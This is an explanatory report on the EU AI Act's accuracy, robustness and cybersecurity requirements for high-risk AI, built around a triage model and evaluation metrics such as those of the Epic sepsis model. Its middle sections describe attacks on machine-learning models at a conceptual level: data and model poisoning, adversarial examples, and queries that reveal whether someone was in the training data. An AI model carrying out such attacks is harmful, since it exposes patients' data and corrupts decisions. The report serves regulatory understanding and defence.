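# Accuracy and robustness requirements for high-risk AI, including resistance to attacks that reveal training data

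## What does the law require of high-risk AI, and who fills in the details?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force in August 2024. It sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places strict duties on high-risk systems. Most other systems face light transparency duties or none. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but doesn't set a number for any of them. Accuracy is how well a system performs the task its maker designed it for. Robustness is its ability to keep performing when inputs or conditions change. Cybersecurity, as the Act uses the term, is resistance to deliberate attack.

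For example, a company might train a hospital triage model on several hundred thousand past emergency department visits. A nurse types in a new patient's age, symptoms, pulse and temperature, and the model returns a priority from one to five. Under the Act, the company is the provider because it develops the system and places it on the market under its own name. The hospital that uses it is the deployer. A hospital that built such a model itself and put it into service would take on the provider's duties too.

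Before the sale, the provider must be able to show that the model ranks patients accurately enough for an emergency department, and that it will keep doing so when the hospital buys new monitors or a bad flu season changes the mix of patients. The provider must also have protected the model against outsiders who might try to manipulate the rankings or extract patient records from it. The law also sets requirements for risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for deployers and human oversight.

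### Which systems count as high-risk

A system can count as high-risk under product law or because it falls on a list of sensitive uses. The product route covers AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, which cover goods such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The system is high-risk only if an outside body must also assess the product. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, quotes this condition from the Commission's draft guidance.

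Annex III lists the high-risk uses, in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. In the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act, point 5 includes credit scoring (though not fraud detection), risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, the dispatch of emergency services, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", which covers the triage model.

A listed system is still exempt from high-risk classification if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision and meets one of the conditions in Article 6(3), for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. AKOS's *High-risk AI systems*, a guidance page from Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that this exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles individuals. Under EU data protection law, profiling includes the automated evaluation of a person's health, so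 a triage model probably does not qualify for the exemption.

It may also qualify by both routes, since software with a medical purpose can be a medical device. The route affects who checks the system and when the duties begin. The European Commission tried to settle such questions in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it put out for consultation. The draft addresses triage systems specifically. According to RAPS, the guidance on Annex III runs to 148 pages, which suggests that officials expect many borderline cases.

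### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The first paragraph of *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that they reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle".

Other parts of the Act help clarify what "appropriate" means. Article 8 ties the requirements to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9, on risk management, allows some risk to remain after the provider has taken steps to reduce it, as long as the remaining risk is acceptable. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) compare Article 15 with the machine-learning literature and infer that providers have to determine the appropriate level of robustness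 for each system and keep revising it. On that reading, a triage model's performance might be sufficient one year but fall short a few years later simply because better models had become available.

"Consistently" and "lifecycle" are harder to interpret because the Act defines neither. Nolte and colleagues consider a statistical reading of "consistently". Machine-learning researchers often track how much a measure such as accuracy varies over time, and low variance could count as consistency. For example, two triage models might both rank 90% of patients correctly over a year, with one's monthly figure staying between 89% and 91% and the other's ranging from 80% to 97%. Only the first would be consistent in this sense, though the Act doesn't specify how much variation is too much. "Lifecycle" might cover only the years in which a system is in use, or it might also include design. The Act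 exempts systems from these requirements during development and testing, unless the testing happens in real-world conditions. But the wording could still mean that a provider should consider robustness while designing the model.

The duty also applies to systems, whereas most research on accuracy and attacks concerns models. A model is one component of a system, alongside sensors, databases, user interfaces and the software that cleans inputs before the model receives them. A filter that rejects a body temperature of 370 degrees makes the triage system more robust without changing the model. A good test result for a model therefore doesn't establish that the whole system performs well. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers must assess each component individually and then derive the performance of the whole from the parts. Their argument relies on the list of technical measures in the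 fifth paragraph, which is qualified by "where appropriate", so a court might well require less.

Article 15(2) requires the Commission, working with bodies such as metrology institutes, to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies". A benchmark is a shared test for comparing systems on the same material. Article 15(2) sets no deadline and does not require providers to use the resulting benchmarks. It mentions accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but does not name cybersecurity.

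The third paragraph, the most concrete, requires providers to declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. Nolte and colleagues read the text as leaving the choice of metric to the provider. Article 13, on information for deployers, extends the duty to the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that a deployer can expect. A hospital comparing two triage products will therefore have figures from both providers, but they may be based on different metrics. The duty to disclose also sets no minimum level, so a provider that honestly declared a poor result would satisfy the third paragraph but might still breach the first.

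Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings. That wording looks stricter than "appropriate". The paragraph lists redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this resilience. For the triage model, a fail-safe plan could be as simple as a paper protocol that the nurse follows whenever the software returns no answer.

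The same paragraph has a special rule for systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape the data that the system later learns from. Suppose the triage model wrongly gives low priority to a certain kind of patient. Those patients wait longer, some go home without seeing a doctor, and the hospital never records how ill they were. If the model retrains on these records, they will appear to confirm its mistake. Nolte and colleagues point out that feedback loops can also affect a model that never retrains, because its outputs change people's behaviour and therefore the data it receives. The special rule does not mention such models, but the general duty of accuracy in the first paragraph may still apply to them.

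The fifth paragraph requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" through the system's vulnerabilities, with protective measures that suit the circumstances and the risks. It then lists AI-specific attacks. Data poisoning is tampering with the training data, and model poisoning is tampering with pre-trained components used in training. Adversarial examples are inputs deliberately altered, often slightly, so that the model gets them wrong. Confidentiality attacks extract or infer protected information, and this item covers attacks that reveal training data. The last item, "model flaws", is vague.

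The Act does not define an AI-specific vulnerability. Nolte and colleagues propose testing whether a weakness would disappear if the model were replaced with rules written by hand by a human expert. A stolen administrator's password would be just as dangerous after the replacement, so it is an ordinary vulnerability. If someone can work out from the triage model's answers whether a particular patient was in its training data, that weakness is AI-specific, because hand-written rules have no training data. The test is a scholarly proposal with no legal force, but it sorts the easy cases clearly. The researchers also stress that the law cannot sensibly demand full protection, since nobody can foresee every attack and attackers adapt to each new defence.

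### Faults under robustness, attacks under cybersecurity

The fourth and fifth paragraphs separate failures by cause, so two equally wrong rankings can fall under different paragraphs. If a faulty blood pressure cuff sends the triage model a wrong reading and the model ranks the patient too low, the problem is one of robustness. It is a cybersecurity problem if a clinic discovers which phrases in a referral letter move its patients up the queue and uses them.

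Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both problems and add an adjective when they need to distinguish them. Non-adversarial robustness concerns noise and distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data a system meets in use and the data it was trained and tested on. Adversarial robustness concerns deliberate manipulation of inputs and, in a broader sense that Nolte and colleagues also record, attempts to copy the model or reconstruct its training data. Only non-adversarial robustness matches what the Act calls robustness. A provider who cites a research paper on "robust" models to show compliance with the fourth paragraph may therefore be offering evidence for the fifth.

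The policy papers that led to the Act treated resistance to attack as part of robustness. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, on which the Act builds. The guidelines included resilience to attack under the principle of "technical robustness and safety" and did not mention cybersecurity. The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI still listed resistance to attack under "robustness and accuracy". According to Nolte and colleagues, the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act was the first official document to separate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it moved attacks to cybersecurity. The older usage survives in Recital 27 of the Act's introduction, which describes "technical robustness" as including resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance.

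Article 15 does not explain why it separates robustness from cybersecurity, but there are two plausible reasons. First, by 2021 the EU already had a body of cybersecurity law, including the Cybersecurity Act of 2019 with its certification schemes, and a separate heading let the drafters connect AI to it. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system certified under such a scheme counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. Second, Nolte and colleagues suggest that errors and unexpected situations are mostly within the provider's control, while the conduct of outside attackers is not, which could justify a different standard of care for each.

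"Cybersecurity" has a wider meaning in the Cybersecurity Act than in the AI Act, because the older law covers accidental threats as well as malicious ones. Nolte and colleagues call the AI Act's division between robustness and cybersecurity artificial and expect it to cause ambiguity. This is awkward for a provider whose certificate is based on the wider meaning. The certificate may rest partly on tests against accidental failure, which the AI Act treats as a matter of robustness, and it creates no presumption that the system meets the robustness requirements.

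### Tampering with training and probing the finished model

Computer scientists have long classified attacks by the attacker's influence on learning, a division that cuts across the Act's list. Marco Barreno and colleagues introduced it in 2006 in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, when the typical target was a spam filter or a system for detecting network intrusions. A causative attack changes the training process, usually through the training data. For example, a spammer sends messages that will end up in a filter's training set, so that the filter learns to misclassify messages. In an exploratory attack, the attacker leaves training untouched and probes the finished model, or analyses it offline, to discover something about it or its training data.

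Exploratory attacks include evasion, because evasion doesn't alter the model. A spammer who tries different wordings until one gets past a filter, for example, leaves the filter unchanged. "Exploratory" therefore covers both getting a wrong answer out of a model and getting information out of it. In the Act's list, data poisoning and model poisoning are causative, while adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks are exploratory.

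Of the two exploratory aims, evasion is easier for the hospital to notice, because it produces a wrong ranking that a doctor may catch. An attacker who queries the triage model to learn whether a certain person once came in with an overdose leaves every ranking correct, and the accuracy and robustness figures in the instructions for use stay true. Even thorough performance tests will not reveal such an attack.

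### Who checks, and against what

Conformity assessment is how a provider establishes, before sale, that a system meets the requirements. Under Article 43 of the Act, the provider carries out the assessment itself for most uses in Annex III, through a procedure called internal control. The provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. No outsider looks at the system before it reaches the market, although national authorities can investigate afterwards.

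Biometric systems are an exception. Providers may assess these systems themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, they must bring in a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure in the product's own legislation, which often also involves a notified body. A triage model that falls only under Annex III would therefore be self-assessed, but a notified body would examine the same model if it were a medical device above the lowest risk class.

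The Act sets only the general requirement, so whoever checks a system needs more detailed criteria. EU legislators have deliberately limited product laws to "essential requirements" since 1985 and left the technical detail to standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. The Commission asks the European standards organisations, which are private bodies, to draft the standards. They do so by consensus, and the Commission assesses the result. If it approves a standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard with legal effect. A provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must treat the system as compliant unless someone shows otherwise.

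That presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", as the European Commission noted in a draft of its request. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow one has to justify its choices from scratch, so the standards will probably determine what most companies do.

For AI, the request went to CEN and CENELEC, two organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission made its first request in 2023, before legislators had finished the Act, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025, which the committee missed. An amended request followed in 2025 and covers Articles 10 to 15, among other provisions. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how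 the standards fitted together. It also judged ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management systems, unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement because it rests on a different understanding of risk.

Under the Commission's checklist for these reviews, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and give objectively verifiable results. It should also avoid interpreting the law. An accuracy standard seems unlikely to meet all these requirements at once. To show a triage provider whether it has passed, a test needs a pass mark, and setting one for "appropriate" accuracy effectively interprets the law.

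If the standards fail, the European Commission may write its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act, with a similar legal effect. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but that it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate and might issue guidance to fill gaps in the meantime.

### The delay of 2026

Most high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU moved the date as it drew near and the standards were still not ready. In its text of the amending law, the Council of the EU (2026) cited the "delayed preparation of standards" among the reasons for reconsidering the timetable.

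The Commission had proposed the change in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under its version, the duties would have begun within six or twelve months of a Commission decision that standards and other compliance tools were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, records that the Council and the European Parliament both rejected that mechanism in favour of fixed dates. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release, members passed the final text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page.

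The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in the regulated products of Annex I. A triage model could fall under either date, depending on its classification. Fixed dates give companies certainty but remove the safeguard in the Commission's version, because the duties will begin even if the standards are unfinished.

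Cuatrecasas lists no change to the wording of Article 15 among the main amendments, but some of the other amendments affect its scope. Under one of them, a provider that lawfully placed at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date may keep selling further units without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A company that sold its triage model to one private clinic in November 2027 could keep selling it to others without meeting Article 15 (the Act has a separate deadline for systems meant for public authorities). A significant change of design ends the exemption. Whether routine retraining counts as such a change will matter a good deal, because a medical model that nobody retrains is likely to get worse.

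Other changes move some of the detail into sector law. Machinery is now in a part of Annex I to which Article 15 does not apply directly, so the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Medical devices stay in their original part of the annex, but the Council of the EU's *Timeline* describes a new mechanism for them and for goods such as toys and lifts. Where sector law already has AI requirements similar to the Act's, the Commission can limit the Act's application through implementing acts. A provider of a triage system classed as a medical device may therefore eventually find some of its accuracy duties in medical-device law.

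### Where the standards on accuracy and robustness stand

CEN and CENELEC (2025) took exceptional steps in October 2025 to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked for a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if it got a positive result in the public enquiry, when national members and stakeholders comment on a draft. In that case, the committee would take up the comments only in the next version.

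Some of the work has moved since then. The July 2026 edition of Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists the standard on quality management, EN 18286, as published. The draft on risk management went out for enquiry in May 2026, as the cover of CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows. A separate standard on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, was still in development in July. (The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.)

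The July list contains no general standard on accuracy or robustness, only narrower projects such as one on evaluating computer vision. The committee originally planned a single document for both, prEN 18229-2, and an earlier data sheet from Portail Qualité lists it under that title. Serbia's standards institute closed a comment period on it on 6 January 2026, and its entry, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), still gives accuracy and robustness as the subject. By July, part 2 was the transparency standard. Transparency had previously shared part 1 with logging and human oversight, but each of the three now had its own part.

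The relabelling has caused some confusion. The catalogue of DIN, the German standards body, lists a draft of part 2 dated January 2027. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* still titles the entry "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract describes a standard on transparency.

The two missing subjects, accuracy and robustness, returned as new projects on 4 August 2026. Accuracy is part 4 (in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*) and robustness is part 5 (in a separate DIN entry). In late August, both entries listed a start date and a responsible working group but no draft. The two projects seem unlikely to meet the late 2026 target.

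The standards on accuracy and robustness could still be ready for 2 December 2027, but there is little slack. The only precedent from this committee is the quality management standard. CEN and CENELEC announced in late October 2025 that its enquiry would begin within weeks, and it was published by July 2026, so enquiry to publication took roughly eight or nine months. At that pace, the accuracy and robustness drafts would need to enter enquiry by early 2027 to be published that autumn, and the Commission would still have to assess and cite them. They may also take longer, because quality management, which concerns how a company organises its work, is arguably an easier subject.

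Even if the standards arrive on time, they may not set the accuracy level the triage provider is looking for. The scope of the old part 2, as ISS reproduces it, refers to "high-level horizontal requirements", meaning requirements that apply across all sectors. If the new parts take the same approach, they are more likely to prescribe how a provider should choose and justify an accuracy level than to set one for emergency departments.

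### A dispute over who writes the rules

It matters who sits on the private committees that are to decide what "appropriate" means for hospitals and job applicants. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the standard-setting process was neither open nor balanced. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 in a case about building materials, and that the Commission should therefore publish the experts' affiliations, meeting minutes and working documents. It also claimed that a few large companies dominated the work.

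The European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail, but it rejected most of the rest. It said a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal, and no standard under the AI Act had been cited when the Commission replied. Drafts and minutes therefore stay confidential, partly to protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished standards. On the balance of experts, the Commission pointed to a questionnaire by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

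That figure is weak evidence, because the Commission conceded that it holds no official statistics and cannot see who employs the experts. "Independents" is also a loose category. The complaint had asked that consultants name the clients they represent, and a count of independents does not show who those clients are. The Commission does have a fair point that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise.

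The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision dated 25 November 2026, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman judged that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But the Ombudsman stressed that transparency matters in any procedure for designing measures that will play a key role in implementing EU law, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho made the request public in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

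The Commission does not have to follow the suggestions, and the present rules give it limited leverage over private organisations. Those rules may change. Adach (2026) reported in October, in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* for the industry group OpenForum Europe, that the Commission had proposed a new regulation to replace the one that has governed European standardisation since 2012.

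## When is a system accurate enough for its purpose?

Until a European standard sets a level, the provider of a high-risk system must decide how much accuracy is appropriate and be able to justify that decision. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) divides the decision into four choices. The provider picks the metrics, decides how to balance them, measures them on suitable data, and sets an acceptance threshold, the measured level the system must reach before anyone may use it. All four involve value judgements as well as technical ones, because they affect which mistakes the system makes and who suffers from them.

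In the Act, "accuracy" means more than the share of correct answers. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, notes that it could include speed. A connected car that recognises an obstacle two seconds late performs badly, while a slow credit-scoring system may harm nobody. He proposes that providers choose their criteria according to each system's risks. For most systems that classify people or cases, the main risk is wrong answers. The most familiar way of counting them can be very misleading.

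### What each metric counts

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, as their example. Suppose 10,000 people have a mole checked by an app, and 20 of them have melanoma. An app that always answers "no" is correct for 9,980 people, so it is 99.8% accurate, but it is useless because it misses every melanoma. A real model might find 18 of the 20 melanomas and wrongly flag 499 of the 9,980 healthy people. It is correct for 9,499 people, so it is only 94.99% accurate.

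Counting the four possible outcomes separately resolves the paradox. The model has 18 true positives (TP), 2 false negatives (FN, the misses), 499 false positives (FP, the false alarms) and 9,481 true negatives (TN). The common metrics combine these counts in different ways.

| Metric | Formula | Always "no" | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 99.8% | 94.99% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 90% |
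| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 100% | 95% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 3.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 50% | 92.5% |
| F1 score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0% | 6.7% |

Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of people with melanoma whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without melanoma whom it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged people who have melanoma. A provider could truthfully report a figure as low as 3.5% or as high as 95% for this model, depending on the measure it chose.

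Precision depends heavily on how common the disease is. In England, only 6% of urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer turn out to be cancer, according to *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use* by NICE, the body that evaluates treatments and technologies for the National Health Service. That is 30 times the rate in the melanoma example. If the model kept its recall and specificity in a group where 6% had the disease, its precision would rise from 3.5% to about 53%. Recall and specificity would probably change too, since a doctor has already filtered out the obviously harmless moles. A precision figure from a specialist clinic is therefore a poor guide to how the same model would perform as a phone app for the general public.

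Many models return a score or a probability instead of a yes or no, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a case is flagged. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a model's performance without fixing a cut-off. For a model that predicts disease, it is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, a model with a high AUROC can still have serious faults. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though no patient would then look ill enough to treat.

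### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

A missed melanoma can kill, while a false alarm usually means a worrying wait and an unnecessary examination. The right cut-off follows from how much worse the miss is. Let C_FN be the cost of a miss and C_FP the cost of a false alarm, counting all harms and not only money. If a person has melanoma with probability p, leaving them alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Flagging is the better decision when the first cost exceeds the second, which happens when

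p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/51, or about 2%, so the app should flag even some people who are almost certainly healthy. If both errors were equally bad, the cut-off would be 50%.

The same weights can be used to judge whether a model is worth using at all. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit, which is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, with each false positive weighted by its harm relative to a miss. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false positive, the melanoma model scores 18 − 499/50, or about 8 per 10,000 people. Always answering "no" scores zero and flagging everyone scores about −180, so the model is the best of the three. But if a miss were only 20 times as bad, the model would score about −7 at this cut-off, and it would be better not to use it. The break-even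 ratio is about 28, and testing cannot establish whether the true ratio is above or below that.

Doctors disagree about how many unnecessary operations are acceptable for each necessary one. Van Calster and colleagues discuss a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, so that surgeons can choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. A common cut-off is a 10% risk of malignancy, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from several countries said reasonable cut-offs range from 5% to 40%. At 5%, they would accept up to 19 unnecessary operations per malignant tumour, and at 40%, up to 1.5. Since specialists in one field differ by a factor of more than 12, no single balance can be "appropriate" for all high-risk systems.

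Every cut-off implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, so a provider can't avoid choosing one by refusing to name it. Some people reject such comparisons, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that putting a patient's death and the efficiency of a health service on one scale is ethically controversial, which is a fair worry. Standard metrics also have ratios built in. Plain accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. In the melanoma example, balanced accuracy treats a miss as 499 times as bad, because there are 499 healthy people for each ill one. The F1 score ignores true negatives, so it gives a model no credit for the healthy people it correctly leaves alone.

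For this reason, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues see advantages in reporting each metric separately, so that outsiders can see what a combined score would conceal. The provider still has to make that judgement when it sets a minimum for each metric. Van Calster and colleagues are sceptical of such minimums. The cut-off needed to achieve at least 90% recall, for example, varies with the model and the population, and so does the resulting number of false alarms. A provider could meet this minimum with a poor model by flagging most of the population. A minimum for recall therefore means little without a limit on false alarms, and setting both again implies a judgement about how many false alarms one miss is worth.

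All of this assumes that the probabilities are right. When a model gives 100 people a 10% risk, about ten of them should turn out to have the disease, a property called calibration. Van Calster and colleagues tested the ovarian model on 894 women and found 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. When they corrected the probabilities, calibration improved. But accuracy and F1 at the 10% cut-off got markedly worse, so a provider that judged its model by accuracy alone would have rejected the correction.

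### Test data and margins of error

A provider needs to calculate its metrics on a test set, which is data kept out of training. The test set should resemble the people on whom deployers will use the system, and small decisions about how to split the data can undermine this. If a hospital has several photographs of one patient, some may end up in training and others in the test set, so the model is partly tested on patients whose photographs it was trained on. Splitting by patient avoids this problem, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues write that it makes the test set harder to balance for properties of individual images, such as which camera took them.

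Even a representative test set gives an uncertain estimate of recall when positive cases are rare. The melanoma test involves 10,000 people, but its recall figure depends on only the 20 who have melanoma. The system detected 18 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of about 70% to 97% (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions). The interval for specificity, which depends on the other 9,980 people, is narrower, from 94.6% to 95.4%.

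Statistical uncertainty matters when there is an acceptance threshold. Suppose the provider requires recall of at least 85%. The measured 90% passes, but the data are also compatible with a true recall of 75%. To show with the usual confidence that a model measured at 90% exceeds 85%, the provider would need roughly 200 melanomas. At the rate in the example, that means testing about 100,000 people. Providers can test fewer people by deliberately collecting extra melanoma cases, since recall depends only on those who have the disease, but they would then have to recalculate precision for the real population. The Act doesn't specify whether the measured figure or the lower end of the confidence interval has to reach the appropriate level.

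### The Epic sepsis model

A large test set makes a measurement of performance more precise, but the measurement can still be of the wrong thing. This happened with a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic told customers that the model's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83.

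*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had scored each patient every 15 minutes. The researchers identified sepsis using public-health surveillance criteria and diagnostic codes backed by clinical signs, and found it in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

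The sepsis model's AUROC was 0.63. At the alert level the researchers examined, it flagged 18% of hospital stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a recall of 33%. Of the flagged patients, 12% had or developed sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

Most of the gap seems to come from what each side counted as a correct prediction. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a summary from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), says that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments. It also says that Epic dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to recognise patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The Michigan team excluded alerts that came after a clinician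 had acted, because they were no help.

Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reported at the time in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong on its own definitions. That makes the case more troubling for a law that relies on declared accuracy, because a provider can honestly publish a figure that is of little use to a hospital.

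In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, broadly in line with Epic's own figures. The new version beat the first at every site, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first in August 2025. Most of the new version's alerts were still false: with the cut-off set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, precision was between 13% and 26%. The cut-off needed to catch that share ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's cut-off could get a very different result.

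The new figures also depend on whether researchers evaluate each hospital stay or each prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version both ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The first evaluation used a common method, taking one score per stay, which for patients with sepsis was the highest in the eight hours before onset. It gave an AUROC of 0.86. The second evaluation checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each correct one rose from 6 to 24.

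The first method makes the model look more accurate partly because it uses hindsight. It ignores false alarms earlier in the stay of a patient who later develops sepsis, but staff can't know in advance which eight hours will matter. Tuttle and colleagues used the unadjusted model in a single hospital network, so their lower figure may not be typical. Wong, Currey and colleagues found a smaller drop when they judged individual predictions, to between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours.

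### Accuracy for smaller groups

An overall figure can also hide large differences between groups of patients. The melanoma model's 90% recall could mean that it found all 17 melanomas on light skin but only one of three on dark skin. Three cases are far too few to show how well the model works on dark skin. The 95% confidence interval for one out of three runs from about 6% to 79%, so the model might be dangerous for people with dark skin or nearly as good for them as for everyone else.

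The sepsis model shows such a difference between age groups. At the cut-off that Tuttle and colleagues used, it caught 67% of cases among patients over 69 but only 35% among those under 34. Yet its AUROC was higher for the younger group, at 0.87 compared with 0.75 for the older. The model ranked young patients well, but their scores were generally low, so a cut-off shared by all ages missed most young patients with sepsis. A provider that reported only AUROC by age group would have concluded that the model worked better for younger patients.

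Combining characteristics makes the groups smaller. Two sexes, four age bands and three skin tones give 24 groups, so 20 melanomas can't include even one case from each. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics the same in the training and test data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that when there are many characteristics, developers often get the proportions right for each one separately but not for their combinations. The test set might have the right share of women and the right share of Black patients but hardly any Black women, so developers would miss a failure that mainly affects Black women.

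The Act's *Annex IV* (European Commission) requires the technical documentation, which authorities can request, to include the system's accuracy for the specific persons or groups on whom the provider intends it to be used. Under *Article 13* (European Commission, consolidated text), the instructions for deployers need to cover performance for such groups only "when appropriate". A hospital may therefore know less than the regulator about how well the system works for some of its own patients.

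When there is little evidence on how well a system works for a group of patients, a health service can add human checks instead of waiting for better data. British authorities did this with DERM, Skin Analytics' system for assessing photographs of skin lesions. NICE's draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), reports that people with black or brown skin made up around 3% of the data. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* reports that DERM has performed about as well for these patients as for others so far, but still recommends a second reading because there have been few cases. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* makes review by a healthcare professional for these patients part of its conditional approval. The extra review protects patients while evidence builds up, but some of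 them benefit less from a system meant to save time.

### Average doctors, best doctors and existing procedures

A provider needs something to compare its system's measured accuracy with. Schnurr derives a general rule from the Act's reference to the state of the art. The minimum should be the average accuracy of humans doing the same task, or that of an existing non-AI system if it is in common use and better than humans. If other AI systems already do the task, providers should include them in the comparison, but only at a level of accuracy that has been established for a reasonable time and isn't exceptional, because otherwise one outstanding product could immediately make all its competitors unlawful.

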